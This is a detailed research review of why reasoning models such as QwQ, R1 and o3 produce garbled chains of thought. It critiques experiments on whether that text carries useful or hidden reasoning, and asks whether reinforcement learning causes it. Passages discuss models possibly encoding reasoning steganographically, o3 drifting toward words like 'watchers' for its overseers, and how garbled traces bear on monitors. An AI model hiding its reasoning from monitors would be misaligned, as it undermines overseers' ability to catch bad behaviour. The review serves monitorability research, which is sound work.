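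In the following invented figures, the score depends only on length. It rises steadily in one case and faster and faster in the other.

| Trace length in tokens | Steady rise: score | Score per 1,000 tokens | Accelerating rise: score | Score per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.45 |

If scores rise steadily, division corrects too much and makes long traces look more legible than short ones. If Jose's scores behave this way, his finding is stronger than it appears, because harder questions still scored as less legible even though the method favoured their longer traces. If the rise accelerates, division corrects too little, and a hard question could look less legible only because its traces are longer. Jose found that garbling is much more common late in a trace, which gives some reason to expect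 acceleration but is also compatible with a constant rate.

A plot of score against length, with separate lines for easy and hard questions, would show whether difficulty matters apart from length. If the lines coincide, length alone can explain the difference in scores. If the line for hard questions is higher at every length, difficulty has its own effect. The rate of onset per 1,000 clear tokens would be better still, because it accounts for trace length without dividing a score by anything.

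The finding could also be circular if difficulty is measured by the model's own accuracy. A server that garbled traces and so caused errors would make the affected questions look hard. This is a serious worry for R1, given the faults in its results. A different model's accuracy on the same questions would be a safer measure.

### Giving the model a complete trace

lbernick tried another way of connecting legibility with accuracy, and described it in a comment on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's output as if the model had written it. lbernick prefilled QwQ with a whole reasoning trace that QwQ had written earlier, generated several answers from it, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's average accuracy on the same question without a prefill. For example, if QwQ is normally right 40% of the time on a question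 but 70% of the time when it starts from a certain trace, that trace is worth 30 points.

This design compares each trace with the average for its own question, which controls for differences in difficulty. It also scores each trace by the percentage of its answers that are correct, instead of by a single right or wrong answer. The benefit of using a percentage may be modest, because a complete trace usually contains a conclusion. If QwQ copies that conclusion into each new answer, ten answers provide little more information than one.

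Less legible prefills led to a higher percentage of correct answers, but the effect disappeared when lbernick controlled for the length of the reasoning. The most likely explanation is that longer traces helped QwQ and also tended to score as less legible, so the result isn't good evidence that garbled text is useful.

Longer traces helped here, which is surprising because they often go with wrong answers. Most of QwQ's traces on these questions may have been shorter than the best length, as they were for some AIME problems in *The Markovian Thinker*. Long traces might also contain more checks, or lbernick's sample might have been unusual. lbernick did not know why longer traces helped and gave no sample sizes or percentages in the comment.

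lbernick chose not to write the experiment up because of doubts about the illegibility scores, and those doubts apply to both halves of the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about garbled text. It is a good illustration, however, of how a relationship that appears to favour illegible reasoning can vanish after one adjustment.

Controlling for length can also hide a real effect. If garbling makes a model lose its place and start again, it lengthens the trace, and comparing that trace only with other long ones leaves some of the harm out of the estimate. The adjustment can even make garbling look helpful. Suppose traces become long either because they are garbled or because the model is following a hopeless approach. The clear traces among the long ones will then mostly follow hopeless approaches, so the garbled ones will look more accurate by comparison.

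### A fairer comparison

The remedy is to match traces on their length when garbling starts. If a trace becomes garbled at token 6,000, its comparison group is the traces on the same question that were still clear and unfinished at that point. The garbling cannot have affected anything earlier, so any extra length it causes afterwards counts as part of its effect. This method requires knowing the position of the first garbled word in each trace.

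All the traces should come from a single server that has passed the checks for faults. If a marketplace sends some requests to a sound server and others to a faulty one, the faulty server will supply most of the garbled traces and many of the errors. Garbling will then appear to cause mistakes on every question, so comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove the problem.

Ideally, each question has about 100 samples, as in Jose's QwQ data. Only questions with both right and wrong answers, and with both garbled and clear traces, can contribute to the comparison. Running a few samples of every question first can identify these, so that only they need the full number of fresh samples.

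For a simple result, subtract the accuracy of each comparison group from the outcome of its garbled trace, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and average the differences. A researcher who has only the final lengths can sort each question's traces into about five bands by length and compare garbled with clear traces inside each band. The equivalent regression is

$$\log\frac{p_{iq}}{1-p_{iq}} = \alpha_q + \beta g_{iq} + \gamma_{b(i,q)}$$

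where $p_{iq}$ is the probability that trace $i$ on question $q$ ends in a right answer, $\alpha_q$ is the easiness of the question, $g_{iq}$ is 1 if the trace is garbled and 0 if it is clear, and $\gamma_{b(i,q)}$ is the effect of the trace's length band. The number of interest is $\beta$. If it is −0.4, a clear trace with a 50% chance of a right answer would have a 40% chance if it were garbled. Separate length bands allow accuracy to rise and then fall, which a single term for length would not. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* offers a useful precedent for the error bars, since it groups them by problem and so avoids treating repeated answers to one problem as unrelated.

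Finding no difference in accuracy is informative only if the sample was large enough to detect one. At an accuracy of around 50%, a study needs about 400 garbled and 400 clear traces for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 1,600 of each for a difference of 5. Jose's set of at least 10,000 QwQ traces might be large enough, depending on how many of the high-scoring ones contain garbled text.

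Accuracy should be reported twice, once counting traces that never reached an answer as wrong and once leaving them out. If garbling affects accuracy only in the first version, its main effect is to use up the available tokens. It would also help to record whether the model had stated its final answer before the garbling began. *Correct, Concise and Complete* counts how many times the correct answer appears in a trace, and a similar search would find traces where the answer came before the garbling. If that answer never changed, a correct final answer shows only that the garbled text did no damage.

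## Testing whether the garbled text helps the model

To find out what a model would have answered without its garbled text, researchers have to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Jose did this with QwQ, and the result is his main evidence that the model makes some use of the garbled text.

### What the text might be doing

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose considers three hypotheses. The simplest is that unstable training left the model with a tendency to occasionally write nonsense that contributes nothing to the answer.

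Another possibility is that the garbled text is vestigial reasoning, a term that Jose credits to Caleb Biddulph but uses differently. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph applies it to patterns that were rewarded only because they occurred alongside right answers, and that persist although they don't help the trained model. Jose applies it to words that contain no reasoning but still help the model, perhaps by triggering further computation in which the useful reasoning happens. Biddulph replied that "vestigial" implies useless, but allowed that a model might become confused if words it was used to seeing were missing.

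Under the last hypothesis, hidden encoding (Jose calls it complex steganography), the model has learned to pack information into words that look meaningless to people, or to reason in concepts that don't translate easily. Jose thinks this is unlikely, because a private language better than English should make illegible traces more accurate than legible ones, and in his repeated QwQ samples they were not. This is a good argument against a superior code, but the samples are also consistent with a code that works only as well as English.

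The hypotheses predict different results if a researcher removes the garbled words but keeps everything readable:

| If the garbled text is... | Delete it | Replace it with dots | Retrain the model on traces without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A by-product, or vestigial in Biddulph's sense | Small loss of accuracy, from confusion | Small loss, from confusion | No loss |
| Vestigial in Jose's sense | Loss | Smaller loss, if any extra tokens will do | Little loss |
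| A hidden code | Large loss | Large loss | Some loss remains |

By-products and Biddulph's vestigial text share a row because neither helps the trained model. They differ only in how the model came to produce them, so no experiment on finished traces can distinguish them.

### The truncation test on QwQ

Jose's test used a blunter method than any in the table:

1. Score one of QwQ's traces in 5,000-character chunks.
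2. Find where chunks start to score 6 or more, and discard everything from there on.
3. Prefill QwQ with the remaining text.
4. Close the reasoning with the usual tag, so that QwQ has to answer immediately.

Jose argued that QwQ should do almost as well with only the legible part of its traces if that part contained all the useful reasoning. But incorrect answers increased by 36%. It is unclear from the post whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, though the loss is large either way. If QwQ were wrong 40% of the time with its full traces (an invented figure), its error rate would rise to about 54% in the first case and 76% in the second.

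Jose stopped QwQ from reasoning any further because, when allowed to continue, it very often wrote at least as much new reasoning, and its accuracy would then have depended mostly on the new text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by removing reasoning traces completely and either letting the model write freely or making it continue from "Thus, the answer is". On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% right when it could write freely and 0% when it had to answer at once. On GPQA Diamond, with the answer choices included, it got 67% and 47%, compared with 79% when it had the full trace.

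Demanding an immediate answer was therefore the right way to find out what the discarded text contributed. It tells us less about what a developer would lose in practice by doing without garbled text, because the developer could let the model continue reasoning from the last clear point.

### Readable steps after the cut

The test's most serious problem is that it also removes useful text. A commenter on Jose's post illustrated this with an invented trace for the sum 43 + 29 + 86 + 12. The trace first works out in plain English that 43 + 29 is 72. The rest repeats the word "marinade", with "parted" and "disclaim" mixed in, but it also contains the next two results, 158 and 170. Cutting the trace before the first "marinade" leaves the model with 72 and two more numbers to add without writing out the steps. Accuracy could easily fall even though the nonsense words did nothing.

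Jose agreed that something like this was happening. His similar results with 500-character chunks don't remove the problem, because smaller chunks only preserve more of the readable text just before the decay. Everything after the cut is still removed, so the model would lose 158 and 170 at any chunk size.

The discarded part often contains the answer. In R1's bromobenzene trace, for example, the boxed answer is in the last and most garbled chunk. Losing the stated answer alone can lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the right answer in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME traces and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 91% to 73%.

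In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a much larger effect in a small model. He gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to school mathematics problems and put errors into the final third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended by stating the answer, but by only 4 points when he removed that statement. Garcia concludes that tests of this kind largely detect where the answer is written. The effect was close to zero in a 32-billion-parameter model, about the size of QwQ, but a model that large can probably redo school mathematics from the working. On the harder AIME problems, the much bigger GPT-OSS-120B still depended on the stated answer.

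The end of a trace also matters when the whole trace is readable. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing the beginning or end of a trace made the final answer harder for a model to predict, while replacing a middle part made it easier. Removing the end of any trace is therefore likely to lower accuracy, so Jose's result needs a comparison with readable traces cut at the same point, which his post does not describe.

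The comparison should use clear traces on the same questions. It also needs some traces cut just after the model has reached an answer, to show how much the cut itself costs when little of value comes after it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Traces | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy after the cut | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled, cut where the garbling begins | 60% | 40% | 20 |
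| Clear, cut at the same token | 60% | 38% | 22 |
| Clear, cut just after an answer | 60% | 56% | 4 |

Here, the cut alone lowers the score by about 4 points, so the discarded text contributed about 16 points in the garbled traces and 18 in the clear ones. Garbled passages would then be almost as useful as ordinary reasoning, though the readable words inside them might account for all of the benefit. If the garbled traces lost only 4 points, the discarded text would have contributed nothing. The last row may underestimate the effect of cutting, because a model can copy an answer that is already in the trace.

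### The cost of an unfamiliar trace

A model rarely encounters a trace that stops mid-thought and is followed by the closing tag, so the cut could confuse it even if the missing text were useless. Jose thought ending mid-sentence was unlikely to explain the loss, since there are usually no well-defined sentences left by the cut-off point. But he kept only text from chunks that scored below 6, and most of that text should still be in sentences.

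Biddulph's example of vestigial reasoning gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Andy Arditi and colleagues rewarded a model for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule while writing irrelevant reasons for its decisions. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its usual reasoning, but 73.6% of the time when Arditi forced it to decide immediately. When he also changed the instructions to stop asking for reasoning, it followed the rule 81.3% of the time.

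The difference of almost 8 points came from the instructions alone. Biddulph thinks unfamiliarity also explains the remaining 18-point loss. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the written reasoning helped the model.

A change of format alone can lower accuracy. In exploratory work for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 7%. Jose expected some loss of this kind and cited an earlier result of about 3–4% from models trained on paraphrased traces. That figure is probably too low a benchmark for his test, because those models had been trained on the altered text and QwQ had not.

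Some models may also notice the editing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigate whether models can tell when someone has inserted or changed text in their earlier output, and warn that tests using prefills could be less valid if they can. Deleting words throughout a trace would be easier to notice than Jose's prefills, which were QwQ's own words in their original order.

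### Deleting the nonsense or replacing it

The commenter who invented the sum suggested a fairer test, in which a capable model deletes only the nonsensical words and the original model answers from the remaining text. The numbers 72, 158 and 170 in the sum would be kept. The commenter expected accuracy not to fall much.

Jose doubted that a model could tell which words to remove, because the models he tried had struggled to make sense of such passages. If the editor removes useful words by mistake, the garbled text will look more important than it is. Researchers can estimate this error by running the same editor on clear traces with random words inserted.

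Text that no person could follow may still be useful to a model, so it is hard to tell what a model can get from damaged text. Chen and colleagues gave each of three models its own GPQA Diamond traces, damaged as shown below, and made it answer immediately.

| Trace provided | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 71% | 79% |
| Same words in random order | 48% | 56% | 70% |
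| Random tokens | 28% | 37% | 49% |
| None | 36% | 44% | 47% |

A trace with its words in random order looks much like token soup, but it kept between about 40% and 70% of the original's benefit. It helped without a hidden code because it still contained the right words, probably including the answer in many cases. Relevant words in QwQ's garbled passages could be helping it in the same way.

Replacing the garbled text with filler tests whether the model benefits just from having more tokens. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so even a row of dots gives it more computation before it has to answer. Redwood Research reports that some recent models can use this extra computation. Its researchers put a problem in the prompt, followed by the numbers from 1 to N, and told the model to answer immediately without reasoning.

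Other evidence suggests that filler is a poor substitute for reasoning. In the table above, random tokens were worse than no trace for two of the three models, and only slightly better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic trained one model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering mathematics problems and another to answer with an empty trace, and both performed poorly. Wang and Reid (2026) also conclude in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that the content of a trace matters rather than its length. None of this rules out Jose's version of vestigial reasoning, because the useful words might be particular ones the model learned to write during training.

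A researcher could test for that by replacing a trace's garbled words with garbled words from QwQ's traces on other questions. If accuracy recovers with the replacements but not with dots, garbled words may act as general triggers. If accuracy recovers only with the original words, those words probably contain something specific to the question, which might be a code or relevant vocabulary that the editor mistook for nonsense.

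All of these tests edit a trace after the model has finished it, so they can miss help that the garbled text gave during writing. If writing "marinade" somehow helped the model to reach 158, deleting the word afterwards would do no harm, because 158 would still be in the trace. To detect that kind of help, the researcher has to intervene while the model is writing. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do this by resampling a sentence many times, keeping the replacements that differ in meaning, letting the model continue from each, and seeing how the final answers change. For garbled text, the researcher would keep the readable replacements.

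A removal test can also miss a contribution that another part of the trace duplicates. If a garbled passage and a readable one each supply the same result, deleting just one does not change the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* that many steps do not truly contribute to a model's answer, but they also point out that removal mainly tests for steps that determine the answer jointly with earlier ones.

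### Whether a step's wording shows that it matters

Separating useful words from nonsense assumes that an editor can recognise useful reasoning by reading it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on readable traces. They measured the importance of a step by its advantage, meaning how much it changes the model's chance of reaching a particular answer:

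$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the chance that the model reaches its original answer from everything before the step, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance once the step has been added. Du and colleagues estimated both by having the model finish the trace 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached that answer. In one geometry problem, a step that began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested checking the problem setup left the chance unchanged. In a later step with the same opening, the model found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

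Steps like the second one are rare. In the main test set, which came from a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly had an effect of more than 10 percentage points in either direction. Judge models that read the traces were poor at finding these steps. The best judge scored about one ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

Training a model specifically for the task helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained model reached about half of the possible score. On traces that ended in a correct answer, it reached only 10–20%. The rest of the information may not be in the text at all, although Du and colleagues tested only small models, mainly on mathematics.

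This makes Jose's doubts about picking out useful words more convincing, since judges have trouble even when every sentence is clear. If 98% of readable steps make no measurable difference, we should expect the same of most garbled steps, so finding this wouldn't show that garbled text is useless. A study would have to compare the share of garbled steps that matter with the share of readable steps that matter in the same traces.

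The method suits garbled text because it requires no editing. A researcher could have QwQ finish its trace many times from just before a garbled passage and many times from just after it, then compare how often the answers are right. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points with 50 completions from each position and about 3.5 with 400.

Some completions that start before the passage will also become garbled, so a difference of zero means only that the passage was no better than what QwQ usually writes at that point. Du and colleagues also note that a necessary step can have no advantage if the model would reliably write it again.

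### Retraining before measuring

If unfamiliarity lowers accuracy, researchers can let the model get used to the change before testing it. Biddulph suggested sampling traces and answers from the original model, removing the illegible tokens or replacing them with dots, and training the model further on the result. If the illegible text conveyed nothing meaningful, the model should learn to do about as well without it.

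Fabien Roger, another commenter, was 90% confident that retraining any of the models in Jose's study on traces without illegible content would lower performance by no more than 3%, and he guessed that careful removal could keep the loss below 1%. He therefore rejected Jose's claim that the illegible text is useful to the model. He does not count text as useful if it only keeps the trace similar to those the model usually produces.

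Jose guessed that the loss would be more than 3%, but only for models or settings whose traces are at least as illegible as o3's are on average. He considered R1's and QwQ's traces less illegible than that, so a small loss for QwQ would confirm Roger's prediction without refuting Jose's. Jose had wanted to run such an experiment but never did.

Roger based his prediction partly on his own retraining experiment, published by Anthropic, which tested whether the exact phrasing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces contained hidden information. He took 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model had correctly answered mathematics problems, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 mathematics problems, so the phrasing appeared to contain little or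 no hidden reasoning.

This method would need changes to work on garbled text. Claude's traces were readable, so a paraphrase could change the words and keep the meaning, but a model asked to paraphrase garbled text might invent a meaning that was never there. Deletion is safer, but it can lower performance. When Roger trained a weaker base model on traces with 5% of the words missing at random, its performance dropped slightly, and with 20% missing it dropped much more. An editor that removes many useful words along with the nonsense could cause a similar drop.

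*LIMOPro* (2025) reports that cutting unimportant steps from training traces made models more accurate and their output shorter on tests including GPQA Diamond. Cui, He and colleagues, in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, choose which steps to cut by deleting each one and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Both studies removed steps because they contributed little, regardless of how readable they were. A researcher testing whether garbled text contributes has to choose what to remove by its legibility instead.

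Training can also teach a model to reason in irrelevant text. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems with formal solutions that a program could check. Models trained on traces unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, describes an experiment on question answering in which training on incorrect traces gave better results than training on correct ones.

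These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that random tokens were little or no better than an empty trace, probably because Chen and colleagues tested models that had never trained on such tokens. A model can apparently learn to answer well after irrelevant text, either by using it in some way or by ignoring it, so a test without retraining is weak evidence about QwQ. These results don't show that QwQ itself learned to do this.

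For QwQ, the experiment would need at least three retrained copies: one trained on the original traces, one on traces with the garbled words removed, and one on traces with those words replaced by dots. The copy trained on the original traces is the right baseline because further training can change accuracy by itself. All three should reason freely during the test. The researcher also has to check that the copy trained on cleaned traces now writes clean traces. If it still writes garbled text, its accuracy can't show whether QwQ can do without it.

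The test has to be large enough to settle a prediction as precise as Roger's. If accuracy is around 60%, each copy has to give about 4,200 answers, or 21 to every question in GPQA Diamond, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 3 percentage points.

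## Judging whether reinforcement learning caused it

Retraining could show whether QwQ needs its garbled text, but not why QwQ started writing it. Jose thinks outcome-based reinforcement learning is the likely cause. His argument in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* has three premises:

1. DeepSeek-V3 almost never writes illegible text.
2. R1 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, often do.
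3. Whether a reasoning model writes illegible traces has little to do with its size, so the cause is not a weakness at staying coherent over long texts.

From these he concludes that the training probably did it.

### What remains of the argument

The second premise no longer holds for R1, whose traces were readable when it was rerun on Novita's server. It may still hold for R1-Zero, which nobody has been able to rerun. DeepSeek noticed R1-Zero's poor readability and mixed languages during development, so an outside provider can't have caused them. But text that mixes languages may still make sense, and DeepSeek's description does not establish that R1-Zero wrote garbled text.

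The first premise is weaker than it looks. R1-Zero started from V3-Base, while DeepSeek-V3 is a finished chat model whose later training taught it to write tidy answers. DeepSeek-V3's clean output therefore doesn't show how V3-Base would write.

Jose's post also does not compare the two models at equal length, and longer outputs have more chances to become garbled. If V3's answers were about 1,000 tokens long and R1's traces about 10,000, then at a constant rate of 0.05 onsets per 1,000 tokens, 5% of V3's answers and 39% of R1's traces would contain garbled text. Reinforcement learning would still have contributed by teaching R1 to write at length, but it wouldn't have made R1 more likely to start garbling in any given 1,000 tokens.

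The third premise rests on very few models. The four with illegible traces come in only three sizes, since R1 and R1-Zero are the same size. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its Claude models. Even if size makes no difference, the server or the sampling settings could still explain the illegibility instead of reinforcement learning.

The evidence of garbling is stronger for QwQ than for R1, since *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reproduced QwQ's high scores. However, Jose's argument compares only DeepSeek models. He did not test the Qwen2.5 model from which Qwen built QwQ, so his study has no earlier scores to compare with QwQ's. R1-Zero can be compared with a related model, but its garbling is unconfirmed, so no model in the study has both confirmed garbling and a related model for comparison.

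A researcher could make the missing comparison for QwQ cheaply, because QwQ and the older model both fit on one rented machine. They would give each model the first 5,000 tokens of the same clear trace, have it continue with the same settings, and compare how often garbled text begins. If the older model garbles its text just as often, reinforcement learning is not needed to explain QwQ's behaviour. The test should also use traces written by a third model, since QwQ may be better at continuing its own writing.

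### Reading the average scores

In a forum discussion in April 2026, nostalgebraist quoted the average illegibility scores from Jose's paper. These averages are more informative when compared with the score of an R1 that writes clearly, which *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* provides.

| Model | Average score | Points above readable R1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 4.59 | 2.31 |
| R1 in the original study | 4.30 | 2.02 |
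| QwQ | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Distillations of R1 | about 3.3 | about 1.0 |
| R1 on Novita's server | 2.28 | 0 |

GPT-4o gives a long, readable trace on a hard science question a score of about 2.3, not 1. QwQ's average is therefore only 1.5 points above what we should expect from clear text, and very different sets of traces could produce that gap. If QwQ's garbled traces averaged 7.5 and the rest averaged 2.28, 29% of all its traces would be garbled. If the gap came entirely from confused or bilingual traces averaging 4, they would make up 87% of the total and no traces would be garbled.

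R1's original scores suggest the truth may lie in between. The first calculation would put 39% of those R1 traces in the garbled group, but only about 20% scored 7 or more, so milder problems must have contributed a good deal to the average. They may have done so for QwQ too.

The distillations learned from R1's output, not from rewards for correct answers, but they still scored about a point higher than readable R1. A model can apparently score that high without any outcome-based training of its own. Smaller models may get confused more often on hard chemistry, or a poor server may have affected them too.

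R1-Zero's average can support opposite conclusions, depending on which scores a faulty server distorted. As nostalgebraist points out, anyone who trusts both original scores must accept that DeepSeek's measures to make R1 more readable achieved almost nothing, since the scores are only 0.29 apart. But if R1-Zero's score is sound and R1's true score is 2.28, the measures lowered the score by 2.31 points, and R1-Zero is good evidence that reinforcement learning without such measures harms readability. If a faulty server garbled both models' output, the comparison is not evidence for either conclusion.

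### Training small models until their text breaks down

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* avoids some of these problems by training models and watching how their wording changes. The SPAR team trained two distillations of R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek. The models attempted each question five times. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Big-Math, a larger collection that also has olympiad problems.

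The team varied the temperature during training, the reward or penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the number of tokens the model should use.

| Training setup | Nonsense in the output | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5, with a bonus for unpredictable text (GSM8K) | Increased during training | Throughout the trace and the answer |
| Temperature about 1.3, or no bonus (GSM8K) | Little or none | |
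| Temperature 1.5, no bonus, longer training (Big-Math) | Occasional | Throughout the trace and the answer |
| Reward for drifting from the starting model | Long runs of repeated symbols | After complete, correct reasoning |
| The same reward at temperature 0.3 | Often none | |
| Tight token budget | None of any use to the model | |

The sharp difference between temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5 makes sense. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate temperature, the share of wrong tokens rises from 6.6% at 1.3 to 32% at 1.5. Almost every attempt at 1.5 will therefore contain stray tokens. When one of these attempts reaches the right answer, the update makes its stray tokens more probable.

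In one trace at this temperature, the model works out how many weeks of babysitting will pay for a phone. It correctly subtracts 240 from 800 and divides 560 by 80, with fragments of Thai, Korean and computer code between the steps. The team concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense.

Only some of this nonsense came straight from the sampling. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" kept turning up in separate training runs, which would be very unlikely if the software were drawing at random from the whole vocabulary. The Big-Math run is better evidence. After training on about 64,000 problems at a temperature of 1.5, the model still wrote occasional nonsense when the team sampled from it at a temperature of 1, so training had changed the model itself.

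Rewarding drift produced a different failure. One model correctly added up the hours in a week of after-work activities, then wrote the same two symbols hundreds of times. Adding junk to a finished answer is the easiest way to differ from the starting model without risking the reward for correctness. At a temperature of 0.3, models with the same incentive often stayed fully readable after two passes through GSM8K, probably because they rarely sampled the odd tokens that training would have reinforced.

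The team had hoped that tight token budgets would force models to compress their reasoning into illegible but useful text. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model learned to use exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. When the team shrank the budget gradually, traces fell to about 180 tokens and were still generally legible, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. This is mildly reassuring about token budgets, though the team warns that larger models might learn to compress their reasoning this way.

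None of these results closely resembles the late decay in Jose's traces. High temperature produced nonsense throughout the traces and spoiled the final answers too, whereas Jose's models answered clearly. Rewarding drift produced junk late in the traces, but only after the useful work, and the junk was repetitive. In R1's bromobenzene trace, the chemical reasoning continued while the text became garbled. The printed SPAR traces contain at most a few hundred tokens of reasoning before any junk, so they are little evidence of what happens at token 8,000.

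A commenter on the SPAR post described a closer case. He was training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for it. To stop this, he penalised traces whose length fell outside a set range. A target of around 600 tokens gave normal text, around 1,000 gave strange text, and longer targets gave complete gibberish. Higher temperatures made the text become garbled faster.

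The trace the commenter printed, about the launch of a games console, begins in plain English and later contains phrases such as "a logical space open around company strain". If a model earns more reward for writing more, even when it has nothing useful to add, its later text might well be the first to lose its meaning. This could be relevant to QwQ, which writes long traces, but the idea rests on one informal project, and the commenter had deleted his logs. Nobody has shown that Qwen rewarded QwQ for length.

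Small models do not readily move their reasoning into illegible text, even when rewarded for it. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes experiments that rewarded a model for illegible traces. In one run the model wrote a lot of nonsense and then a legible trace, and in another it repeated its last sentence many times. The author warns that the model was weak and the training small in scale. Still, both this result and SPAR's suggest that models learn to add nonsense to readable reasoning much more easily than they learn to reason in illegible text.

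### Does rewarding answers erode English by default?

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce garbled text, which few people doubt. People disagree about whether it normally does so when a developer takes no steps to prevent it.

Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research who has studied o3's traces at several stages of training, thinks that reinforcement learning at least changes what words mean in the traces. He also expects it to compress the traces, because developers commonly penalise long ones. nostalgebraist thinks that the effect depends on the details of training, and especially on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning began, so a model that starts with clear traces may well keep them. However, neither expects an efficient private language, and both think that o3's repetition of the same few words contributes nothing to its reasoning.

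Jose suggests that the wording might decay because strong training concentrates on the tokens that link one line of reasoning to the next and neglects the text around them. He cites research in which reinforcement learning sometimes worked better when it ignored the 80% of tokens that the model was most certain about. The tokens that mattered most tended to be these links. His explanation is possible, but the research shows only that training can work without adjusting most tokens, not that the neglected text becomes garbled.

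Meta reported a more direct observation from training its Code World Model, an open model for programming. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, especially in long software tasks, when some attempts succeeded despite containing it. One would predict this from a reward that covers a whole attempt, and it happened outside OpenAI and DeepSeek. nostalgebraist accepts it as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but not as an explanation of why some leading models are so much more readable than others.

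**OpenAI's models.** The best record of one model's wording during training is for o3. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The model rarely used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but it later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing the task. Researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the change.

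This supports Schoen, because the same model changed while developers were rewarding capability. But it is evidence of shifting meanings, not of garbling. A sentence about "watchers" is grammatical and might get a low illegibility score from GPT-4o, even though a reader who didn't know the word's new meaning could misunderstand it.

The garbled text in the released version of o3 seems to have another source. Schoen says that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before safety training. A reply to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that he thinks the most likely cause was the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to imitate examples of reasoning about its safety rules. If he is right, the most famous garbled traces are poor evidence that rewarding correct answers causes garbling. Only a few traces from before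 safety training are public, so the claim depends heavily on his account.

According to the same reply, o3 scored as more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a comparison of model families, although Claude's traces are much cleaner. Odd wording evidently doesn't always stop a monitor from catching bad behaviour, at least in the situations the comparison covered.

Non-Latin tokens made up 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning, an abrupt rise from the 0.012% Apollo had found in a version of GPT-5.2. Schoen sees this as another case of drift, whereas nostalgebraist sees it as another case of OpenAI's models being odd. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its later models partly on o3's traces, in which case the peculiarities of these models would count as one piece of evidence, not several. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to decide between these explanations. The 34-fold increase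 over GPT-5 is hard to dismiss, but it is an increase in language mixing and not necessarily in garbled text.

Jose found no illegible traces from Claude and suggested that Anthropic might have used less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than other developers. Schoen thinks Anthropic's training put pressure on the traces themselves, whether or not the company intended it.

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that from Claude 4.5 onwards it stopped directly rewarding or penalising reasoning traces, but still started by training these models on traces from earlier ones. Their traces did not become less readable. nostalgebraist takes this as evidence that a good starting style helps, since models without direct supervision should otherwise have drifted. Schoen replies that traces also leaked into the grading of some later models by accident, so no Claude model has been free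 of pressure on its traces. It isn't obvious that an accidental leak, with no instruction to reward clear writing, would keep traces readable. But because of the leak, Claude isn't a clean test of what happens without supervision.

**Other open models.** *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* calls Qwen3 a special case because Qwen trained it on clean traces twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning. We cannot tell from the finished model alone how its traces looked before the second round of training on clean traces. The same could be true of other models with readable traces whose developers say less about their methods.

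1a3orn examined DeepSeek V3.2, a newer model than R1, and found that early sentences in its traces are fairly complete, while later ones drop verbs and even spaces, and Chinese words occasionally appear. DeepSeek penalised both length and language mixing during training, so one might suspect the model was developing a more compact language.

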